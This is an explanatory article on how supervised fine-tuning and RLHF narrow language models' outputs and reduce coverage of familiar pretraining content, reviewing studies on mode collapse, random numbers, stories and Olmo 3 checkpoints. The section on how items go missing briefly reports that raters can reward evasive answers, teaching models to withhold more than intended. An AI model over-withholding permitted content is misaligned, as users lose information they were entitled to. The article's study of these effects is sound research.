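# Loss of coverage of familiar pretraining content after fine-tuning and RLHF

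## Pretraining, post-training and what coverage means

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns facts, phrases, stories and stock examples from an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. It makes models much more useful but also tends to make them repetitive. When asked the same open question many times, a tuned model (one that has been through some post-training) often gives the same few answers, even if the pretraining text was full of other well-known ones. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few responses mode collapse. It is hard to tell from the outputs alone whether a model has lost the other answers or still contains them but almost never produces them.

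### How a base model learns and how it produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights (its learned numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This maximises the sum of log π(next token | text so far) over all positions, where π stands for the model's probabilities. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The institute released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage, which makes Olmo 3 useful for studying what each stage does.

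Because that objective uses a logarithm, a model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works through the simplest case, a single yes-or-no outcome, where the best-fitting probability is the share of "yes" in the training set. So if texts that begin like a given prompt go on to one particular answer 40% of the time, a good base model should give that answer a probability of roughly 0.40. In the same yes-or-no case, an outcome so rare that it is missing from the training set gets a fitted probability of zero. Real networks generalise, so they generally give such outcomes some probability, but rare material still starts with a low probability before any tuning.

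To produce text, the network gives each candidate token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Temperature, T, is a sampling setting that divides the scores before the softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Below 1, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5 a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Near zero, the model picks the top token almost every time. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95, and discards the rest.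 Either setting can narrow output without any training, so a fair comparison of a base model with a tuned one needs the same settings for both. For this reason, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

### What each stage of post-training takes in and changes

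A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives only the name and the dates of both terms.

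Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion by training the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data are now responses meant as examples of good answers, and another model may well have written them. Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions that came from just two other models.

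In reward modelling, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network then learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people would choose. The language model itself does not change at this stage. The scores reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, those people were about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers, as Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models*.

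Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the yardstick to use. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

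The KL term is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over the tuned model's own responses. The starting model is normally the one that SFT produced. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. Lambert contrasts SFT, which updates the model token by token towards one specific response, with RLHF, which grades whole responses and also makes the ones that score badly less likely.

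Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. The model doesn't have to generate responses during training, so DPO takes much less compute than RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of human preferences to score answers, for example by checking whether a number is correct or code passes its tests. *WildTrace* (2026) summarises a common version, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question and the algorithm compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group. Olmo 3 Think's training at this stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. Its developers also applied this kind of training directly to the base model, without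 SFT or DPO first, which lets researchers separate the effects of the stages.

Post-training used to take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for pretraining GPT-3, against 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning on the largest InstructGPT models. Post-training's share has grown since, and Lambert expects it to keep growing. The two phases also overlap more than they did. The last part of Olmo 3's base training deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so even its "base" model did not learn only from naturally occurring text.

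### Familiar content and coverage

Familiar content means the concepts, facts and examples that occur often in the pretraining data. Coverage is the share of a reference set of valid items that a model produces in a given number of samples. A coverage figure means little without the reference set and the number of samples used to compute it.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an item has probability p of turning up in one draw. The chance that it fails to turn up in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding over all the items gives

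expected number of distinct items = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ),

and dividing by the size of the reference set gives expected coverage. The addition is legitimate even though the items compete with each other for probability, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. Ecologists use the same sum for the number of species in a catch of n animals, as Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, sets out. It also works when each response contains a list of items, provided that p means the chance that a response includes the item and n counts responses.

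In a made-up example, the prompt is a request for one of Aesop's fables, the reference set is five fables that nearly everyone knows, and the base model's answer is always one of the five.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of appearing in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| The Tortoise and the Hare | 0.40 | 0.994 |
| The Boy Who Cried Wolf | 0.25 | 0.944 |
| The Fox and the Grapes | 0.15 | 0.803 |
| The Ant and the Grasshopper | 0.12 | 0.721 |
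| The Lion and the Mouse | 0.08 | 0.566 |

The last column adds up to about 4.0, so ten draws should yield four of the five fables on average, a coverage of about 81%. Fifty draws would yield 4.98. Even without any tuning, a set of ten draws misses the least common fable more than 40% of the time. Any training that moves probability towards the fables at the top of the table makes such misses more frequent.

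Real reference sets are much bigger, and a model may need a very long time to produce everything it can. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, prompted models 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems each time. GPT-4o produced 702 distinct valid theorems. Li and colleagues used the number that had appeared only a few times to estimate that the total would reach about 1,189 if the querying continued for another hundred times as long. They tested only tuned and commercial models, so the gap can't be attributed to tuning. It does illustrate the distinction Eriksson (2026) draws in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* between how much a butterfly collector could discover and how much they will discover on a trip of a given length. Coverage is like the second quantity, since it measures what a model produces in a given number of queries.

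### Coverage against accuracy and variety of wording

A model that replied "The Tortoise and the Hare" every time would be 100% accurate but cover 20% of the set, because accuracy measures whether each answer is valid, and repetition doesn't lower it.

The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is closer to coverage but not the same. Its formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ, is the one above with all the correct answers pooled into one item. Some papers call this quantity "coverage", including *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which uses the word for the fraction of problems that any sample solves. A model's accuracy can rise a lot while its pass@k hardly changes. On grade-school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model was right on 56% of attempts and the Think version on 93%, yet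 both solved 94–97% of the problems within sixteen tries.

Chen and colleagues define coverage differently. They measure how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. Applied to a base model and its tuned version, this would show what share of the base model's output had become at least N times rarer, which is arguably closer to what people worry about than a count of distinct items.

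Coverage is separate from variety of wording, so ten retellings of the same fable in ten styles count as one item. Li and colleagues merge "Theorem of Pythagoras" with "Pythagorean theorem" before counting. Karouzos and colleagues score distinct word sequences and distance in meaning separately, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. The count also depends on what researchers accept as an item. When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, principles and the like, GPT-4o's count rose from 702 to 974.

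### How an item goes missing

Suppose that The Lion and the Mouse stops appearing after tuning. There are three ways this could have happened, with quite different consequences.

The fable may be erased, meaning the weights no longer hold it. No prompt, temperature or number of samples will then recover it, except by luck. A user has to find the fable elsewhere and paste it in, and a developer has to train on it again or return to an earlier version of the model.

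A familiar item may be crowded out, meaning that it is still in the weights but is now very improbable. If tuning cut its probability from 0.08 to 0.001, ten samples would include it about 1% of the time. A user can often recover it by asking for a longer list, asking for less obvious examples or giving a hint about a lion. The fix is to change the sampling or the training objective, which requires no new knowledge.

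These two are hard to tell apart by sampling, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an item missing from the samples may only be rare. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three tuned models, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to recognise correct answers. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. An item's absence from many samples is therefore weak evidence that it was erased.

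The item may also be withheld, meaning that the model could output it but has been trained to decline, as with a request to recite song lyrics. The model typically refuses or gives a vague substitute, and sampling again produces more of the same. Users can look for the item in another source, and the developer can change the policy. The developer may have intended the gap, but that isn't always so. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that raters who check responses against a set of constraints can end up preferring evasive ones, which would teach a model to withhold more than anyone intended.

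The superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, holds that a model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining and that tuning teaches it format and style. If so, tuning should erase little. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account, now that reinforcement learning takes so much computation and changes so much behaviour. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) partly supports the hypothesis. Laubrock compared how well six base models and their tuned versions could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The information was easy to read off the models' internal states, but tuning on average made their stated answers worse. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Both tasks involve judging text already in the prompt, however, and recalling a fable from memory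 may work differently.

A fourth possibility is that the base model couldn't produce the item either. In that case tuning did not cause the failure, and undoing it would not help. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, with or without a direct question at the end. Recall is tested by asking about the same fact without the passage. Storing missing facts requires more pretraining data or a bigger model, while recalling stored ones requires better post-training or letting the model reason before it answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

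Calderon and colleagues tested only finished models, not their base versions, so the recall failures they found could have arisen in either pretraining or post-training. Attributing a gap to post-training requires testing the base model on the same reference set, with the same number of samples and the same temperature. The base model also needs a prompt it can continue as text, such as the opening of a list of fables, or it may fail only because of the prompt's format.

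## How much narrower tuned models are than their base models

In most published comparisons, tuned models give a narrower range of answers than their base models. The drop ranges from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the model and on what the researchers count. Few of these comparisons use the same reference set, number of samples, temperature and prompt for both models.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

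Much of the interest in this question goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), a blog post that compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, davinci, with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, to the effect that there is no single answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied far more. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across similar prompts, text-davinci-002's top number had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% for an even spread.

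To test whether tuning had acted like a lower temperature, Janus raised the temperature. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the usual reply until it became incoherent. Janus also edited replies halfway through and let the model continue from the edit. Most continuations returned to almost the same closing sentence.

Janus blamed RLHF for the narrowing, including in the post's original title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of supervised training. The observations still stood, but the best-known example of RLHF narrowing a model had not involved RLHF.

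In 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, to the comparison. This model had no peak at 97. The post measured narrowness by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

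Commenters found two problems with this test. It first used davinci as the base model, but text-davinci-002 and 003 both descend from code-davinci-002. The author added code-davinci-002, and the conclusion hardly changed. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the test measured the entropy of the next token. This might be normal even in a model that always arrives at the same plot, because many words could be possible at each step. One commenter recalled a tuned model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and had also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's.

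More systematic work followed. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by RLHF. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and scored each set in three ways:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. It measures variety of wording.
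- Embedding distance uses a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between them.
- Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that judges whether a sentence from one summary implies or contradicts a sentence from another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

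The RLHF summaries were much less varied on the first two measures and not meaningfully different on the third. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences on any measure. They suspected that the measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, work badly on long responses. The study compared two kinds of tuning, so it doesn't show how much narrower either tuned model is than its base model. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*, O'Mahony and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning reduces the variety of responses to a single prompt.

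### Newsgroup topics covered in 500 messages

The most direct measurement of coverage comes from *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating training data. The base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B wrote messages for Usenet newsgroups, an early form of internet forum. Each model chose the newsgroups itself, and coverage was measured against the 20 groups in a standard data set. In 500 messages, the base model covered 19 groups, missing only talk.religion.misc. For the instruct model, the paper's text gives 14 groups, but a chart caption gives 60%, which would be 12. The paper doesn't resolve the difference, so coverage fell from 95% to either 70% or 60%.

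In 500 draws, a group with a probability of 0.6% would appear at least once about 95% of the time, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Any one of the missing groups therefore probably had less than 0.6% of the instruct model's probability, compared with 5% if all the groups were equally likely. Zhu and colleagues sampled the base model at temperature 0.7 and the instruct model at 1.0. The lower temperature makes the base model's output less varied, so the gap would probably be wider at equal temperatures.

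A count of covered groups is easy to interpret, but a single message is enough to cover a group, however poor the message is. Zhu and colleagues provide a partial check by training a small classifier on each set of messages and testing how well it sorted messages into newsgroups. The classifier reached 29% accuracy with messages from the 70B base model and 30% with messages from the 70B instruct model, so covering more groups brought no benefit there. With the 8B versions, the base model's messages were clearly better, at 41% against 26%.

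The same study shows how embedding distance can mislead. Average similarity was higher for the instruct model on newsgroup messages (0.256 against 0.162 for the base model), emails (0.450 against 0.350) and school maths problems (0.421 against 0.313), as one would expect if tuning narrows output. It was lower on a coding task (0.389 against 0.468), but Zhu and colleagues found that the base model was repeating phrases from the examples in its prompt.

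They also prompted GPT-4o to write maths problems in the role of many different people, which lowered its similarity score to 0.308, about the same as the base model's. They attributed the drop mostly to decorative details from the roles rather than to variety in the problems themselves. The score is also hard to interpret, because a rise of 0.1 in average similarity could correspond to losing one topic or ten.

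### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps. Liu sampled ten answers at temperature 1.0 to each of the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A program then put two answers in the same cluster if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters found in either answer appeared in both. The number of clusters for a question could range from one, if all ten answers were much the same, to ten, if no two were alike.

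The ten answers to each question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for the instruct version. All ten fell into one cluster on 1.0% of the questions for the base version and on 28.5% for the instruct version. Liu ran the same test on two other base models and the models tuned from them, and found much smaller drops.

| Base model | Tuned model | Clusters, base | Clusters, tuned |
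|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | 9.28 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tülu 3 8B | 9.46 | 9.31 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. So the Qwen result is real but not typical, and a single figure for how much tuning narrows a model would be misleading.

The Qwen gap also depends heavily on answer length, which Liu had capped at 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, the instruct model averaged 3.02 clusters with that cap, 7.46 with a 100-token cap and 8.30 with a 200-token cap. Liu attributes part of this rise to the measure itself, since longer texts tend to share a smaller proportion of their character pairs. Some narrowing remained with the 200-token cap, as 8% of the questions still produced only one cluster, while Liu puts the base model's rate at about zero for every length.

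The results vary widely with the clustering method. On the 200 questions, entailment classifiers put all ten of the instruct model's answers into one cluster only 6–9% of the time, against 28.5% for character pairs. On the full set of 790 questions, character pairs gave 40% and embeddings 79%. Much of this gap comes from 322 questions on which the answers varied in wording but fell into a single embedding cluster. If the embeddings are right, the model was rephrasing one answer, and a measure based on spelling overstates the variety a reader would notice. In Liu's example, all ten replies to a question about eating watermelon seeds were that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

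It's not clear how far to trust the 79%. Liu ran two unrelated embedding networks on the same answers to 50 questions. For most questions, both networks put all the answers into one cluster, but their cluster counts for individual questions correlated at only 0.033. Liu treats this as independent confirmation. It could just as well mean that the result depends largely on the cut-off for "similar", since two good measures of similarity should at least roughly agree about which questions had the most uniform answers.

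None of these clusterings measures whether an answer is true. Many TruthfulQA questions have one right answer and a popular wrong one, so a model whose replies fall into nine clusters is probably wrong in several of them. Liu inspected some of the base model's answers and judged them meaningful rather than random, but meaningful answers can still be wrong.

### Stories and model size

A larger base model has learned more, so it might keep more of its variety after tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with two families of released models, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another language model then described each story in one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the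 genre. Springer and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of the words for each attribute, averaged over the eight attributes.

Entropy rose with size among base models but fell among their tuned versions, so the gap was widest for the largest models. NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, had found the same reversal with ordinary prompts. Springer and colleagues also tried prompts that encourage variety, such as having the model brainstorm ideas first or write up to 32 different stories in one conversation. These prompts raised the tuned models' entropy but left it below that of the base models. Writing several stories in one conversation also stopped entropy from falling with size for Llama, but not for Qwen.

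Springer and colleagues show results for the released models only as curves, but they give numbers for smaller models they trained themselves. At 2.5 billion parameters, average entropy fell from 8.56 for the base model to 6.88 after SFT. If these figures are in bits, the unit the paper uses for its data sets, the drop is like going from about 380 equally likely labels to about 120. The drop was 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.8 at 1 billion and 1.7 at 2.5 billion, so it didn't grow steadily with size over this small range.

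Entropy reflects how evenly a model spreads its outputs across items, which a count of items doesn't. Suppose a model sets 491 of its 500 stories in a village and one in each of nine other places. It covers ten places, but the entropy is about 0.19 bits, against 3.3 bits for an even split. Entropy is therefore closer to the variety that someone who asks for only one or two stories will see. It is an imperfect measure of lost content, though, because it would treat labels such as "forest" and "woods" as different places, and it may rise when a base model's story drifts into nonsense.

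### Random numbers, games and poems

Random numbers are a cleaner test than stories because the right distribution is known in advance. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each model. They tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and four tuned models built on each. Even the base models gave 7 more often than any other number, but the tuned models gave it far more often. The tuned models' distance from an even distribution, measured by the chi-squared statistic, was roughly ten times as great as the base models' or more. Meta's own tuned version of Llama gave 7 most of the time.

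West and Potts then repeated Janus's temperature test more carefully. They raised each tuned 8B model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the added randomness had produced replies that weren't valid numbers.

In a variation on this experiment, the prompt asked for ten random numbers in a single reply. The tuned models' totals became much more even, and at 70B three of the four were closer to an even distribution than the base model, because the tuned models rarely repeated a number within a list. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about 6.8 different numbers on average, so about three of the ten are repeats. The base models also most often had three repeats, while every tuned model most often had none. Within one list, the tuned models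 covered more of the numbers than a random process would, although they covered them much less evenly across separate requests. Tuned models can therefore appear to have broader or narrower coverage depending on whether the researcher asks for many items once or one item many times.

This predictability made the tuned models worse at games. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places, and an opponent with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who chose each place with equal probability would have a net score (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of 71. The 70B base model scored 51, and the four tuned models scored between −38 and 6. The base models also did best at both sizes in rock-paper-scissors, but by a smaller margin.

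West and Potts had people judge four-line poems by three of the 70B models, the base and two tuned ones. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics. The judges made 720 pairwise comparisons, choosing the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Preference was almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34).

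Four topics is a small sample, and originality doesn't measure coverage, since a model could write one highly original poem over and over. The poems themselves are better evidence of repetition. All five poems about sleep from Meta's tuned model begin with "Softly", while the base model's five all begin with different words.

### Simulated populations and the comparison with web search

Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants, which requires the simulated people to differ from one another. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested whether they do by comparing the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the whole population, on two tasks with good human data. Total spread alone can't show whether individuals differ. If a hundred people each associate a different colour with a word and always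 name that colour, and another hundred each name a random colour every time, both groups will give a wide range of answers, but only people in the first group have different concepts.

No model matched human diversity, and models trained with RLHF or a variant that uses AI feedback were generally less diverse than their instruction-tuned counterparts. As in Kirk and colleagues' study, both groups of models had already been tuned to some extent, so the comparison supports the view that later stages narrow output further but doesn't show how much diversity instruction tuning had already removed.

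Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, asked 27 models questions about 155 topics and measured the variety of factual claims in the answers. Nearly all of the models produced less varied claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to produce more varied claims than older ones, and larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones.

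The study doesn't show that tuning is responsible, because it has no base-model control. A search returns pages by many authors, and a base model trained on those pages might already produce a narrower set of claims, for example because rare claims start with low probabilities or because the developer filtered the data. The finding that larger chatbots are narrower fits Springer and colleagues' result for tuned models, but only a test of the matching base models could show whether the two results have the same cause.

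### Whether the prompt explains the gap

Researchers often give base models a few examples to continue, but give tuned models an instruction in a chat format. Varied examples might encourage varied output, so some of the apparent effect of tuning might come from this difference in prompts.

Examples in the prompt can't alone explain the difference between base and tuned models. West and Potts gave neither kind of model any examples and used nearly the same wording for both, but still found a large gap in how varied their random numbers were. Zhu and colleagues gave both models three examples, and the instruct model still missed at least five more newsgroups than the base model. Their coding task shows that examples can make a base model less varied, because it may copy them.

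The chat format is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. In these studies, the tuned model received an instruction in its usual format, and the base model received plain text. Springer and colleagues' story test has the same mismatch, since the base models continued an opening and the tuned ones followed a request. The old OpenAI models all accepted plain text, so Janus could give the base and tuned models identical prompts. Text-davinci-002, the tuned model, was still much narrower on prompts laid out as a question and answer, so the gap can appear without a difference in format.

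Prompt format still made a large difference. When Janus's prompt imitated a Python session that called a random-number function, text-davinci-002's probabilities became fairly flat, even flatter than davinci's. The same code inside a chat layout worked much less well. Another user, Riley Goodside, had posted GPT-3's repetitive and mostly wrong descriptions of the shapes of letters. Janus suspected that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from text-davinci-002 with a prompt that described several letters in deliberately different ways.

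That evidence comes from one 2022 model. A proper test would give the base and tuned versions of a current model both kinds of prompt, and none of these studies does that. Coverage measured in the chat format is a reasonable estimate of what users will see, but it may be well below what the tuned model could produce with a different prompt.

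## How supervised fine-tuning narrows output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model's output before the model is trained on any reward or human preference. Text-davinci-002, the model that drew attention to mode collapse, had gone through supervised training but no RLHF. The usual explanation, based on the loss that SFT minimises, is correct but incomplete. Experiments suggest that the choice of training examples matters more.

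### The loss and the other valid answers

For a prompt x and an example response y, SFT minimises

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining objective, except that only the response's tokens count towards it. At each position, the target probability is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this target "one-hot".

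If the example's token has probability p, a training step raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The reduction is the same whether the other token would have led to a wrong answer or to a good one that the example's writer didn't choose.

In the earlier made-up example of five fables, the base model gives The Tortoise and the Hare a probability of 0.40 and The Lion and the Mouse 0.08. If each title is a single token and training repeats one example whose answer is the Tortoise, with a step size of 1, five steps raise the Tortoise to 0.85 and lower the Lion to 0.024. The chance that ten draws include the Lion at least once falls from 57% to about 22%. Further steps would continue the trend, because the loss reaches zero only when the Tortoise has a probability of 1.

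*SED-SFT* (2026) describes this narrowing as quick convergence on a single correct path. It adds that the narrowing is harmless where only one token makes sense, because preserving alternatives there is unnecessary and can lower accuracy.

Pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and still produces varied models, because its data includes many different continuations of similar openings, so the loss alone does not explain why SFT narrows output. An SFT set usually contains each prompt once, with one response. But a network uses the same weights for similar prompts, so a thousand differently worded requests for a fable, answered with varied fables, should still teach it to vary its answers. One response per prompt is therefore most damaging when the model trains on the same examples many times and memorises them, or when the responses to similar prompts are alike.

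Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how much ordinary SFT narrows output when no other tuning follows it. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example responses, and scored how much the word sequences in different responses to the same prompt overlapped, from 0 to 100. For the three models with no earlier tuning, overlap on short open-ended prompts rose from 8–14 to 36–45, and a language model rated the responses higher in quality than before. Overlap increased for every model on both test sets, except for Qwen3-8B on short stories. That model had already been through other post-training and still tended to reason step by step.

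Klypa and Cherednichenko then changed the loss. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, so unusual tokens count for relatively more. GEM applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. The copy gets close to the target while the real probabilities are still fairly spread out, so the training signal weakens sooner. Their own loss, TOFU, combines the two. On the same three models and prompts, overlap was 22–29 with focal loss, 18–28 with GEM and 16–21 with TOFU. Quality scores on a five-point scale were 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with TOFU than with ordinary SFT.

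Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that SFT narrows output both by neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and by eroding what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence for these two separate causes is indirect, since any loss that produces weaker updates will leave a model closer to where it started. Overlap in wording also doesn't measure coverage, although a classifier that judges whether responses differ in meaning ranked TOFU first too. Making tokens more random doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In experiments for the entropy-preserving method, adding a general reward for randomness to SFT raised token entropy but did not improve pass@32.

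### Examples from one or two teachers

Developers now often have another model write the example responses. Suppose this teacher is the narrowed model above, which gives the Tortoise 85% of the time and the Lion 2.4%. A student that fits the teacher's examples well will give much the same proportions, even if its own pretraining was far more balanced. Adding a second teacher helps only if the fables it produces most often are different.

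Springer and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each from a large collection of synthetic short stories with labelled topics and characters. Each set covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. After ordinary SFT, a 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories with more varied topics when its training set was more varied. A similar test with 8, 12 or 23 types of character gave the same result. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models, because the method and the amount of data stayed the same.

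On a standard instruction data set, Springer and colleagues also found that the models that best predicted held-out example responses told the least varied stories, and that more training examples reduced variety further. A larger model can fit the examples more closely, which may be why larger tuned models told less varied stories than smaller ones in their test.

### The chat template

SFT normally wraps every example in the same chat template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model may therefore learn to associate the markers with the narrow range of responses in the SFT data. Without the markers, it might answer more like the base model. The comparisons of base and tuned models described earlier couldn't separate this effect from a change in the model itself.

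In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) prompted five tuned models both with their full chat template and with the bare instruction, sampling at temperature 1.0. The nine tasks included common-sense questions, story completion and requests for news items, travel destinations and books. Responses to the bare instruction were more varied in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between completions of five-sentence stories from 0.19 to 0.38 and raised the entropy of book recommendations from 1.49 to 4.03.

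The template's exact markers don't seem essential, since replacing them with meaningless ones in the same layout, or with plain labels for the user and the assistant, still gave less variety than the bare instruction. Next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present. Asking a small Llama model to be creative barely changed its stories and made its book recommendations much more repetitive, with entropy falling from 2.15 to 0.95.

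Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B themselves, once with the template and once on plain instructions. They prompted each model in the format it was trained on. The plain-instruction model's output was more varied on eight of the nine tasks, but on two of the three story tasks the difference was small (0.391 against 0.377 on one of them). The comparison leaves out the base model's diversity, so it can't show how much narrowing SFT caused without the template.

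Some of the variety seen without the template is probably worthless. The model trained with the template solved 39% of grade-school maths problems when the template was present and 24% when it was missing. Its best answers to general questions were also worse without it. An unfamiliar format may lead to off-topic answers, which increase embedding distance. But on WebQuestions, a test of factual recall, the same weights scored 8.9% without the template and 3.5% with it, compared with 9.2% for the base model. Erasure of the facts therefore can't explain the lower score with the template.

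### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3's intermediate releases to find out which training stage narrows output. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from news summaries and code to stories and contested questions about values. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, using 500 prompts for most tasks. They mainly measured the embedding distance between final answers, after removing any written reasoning.

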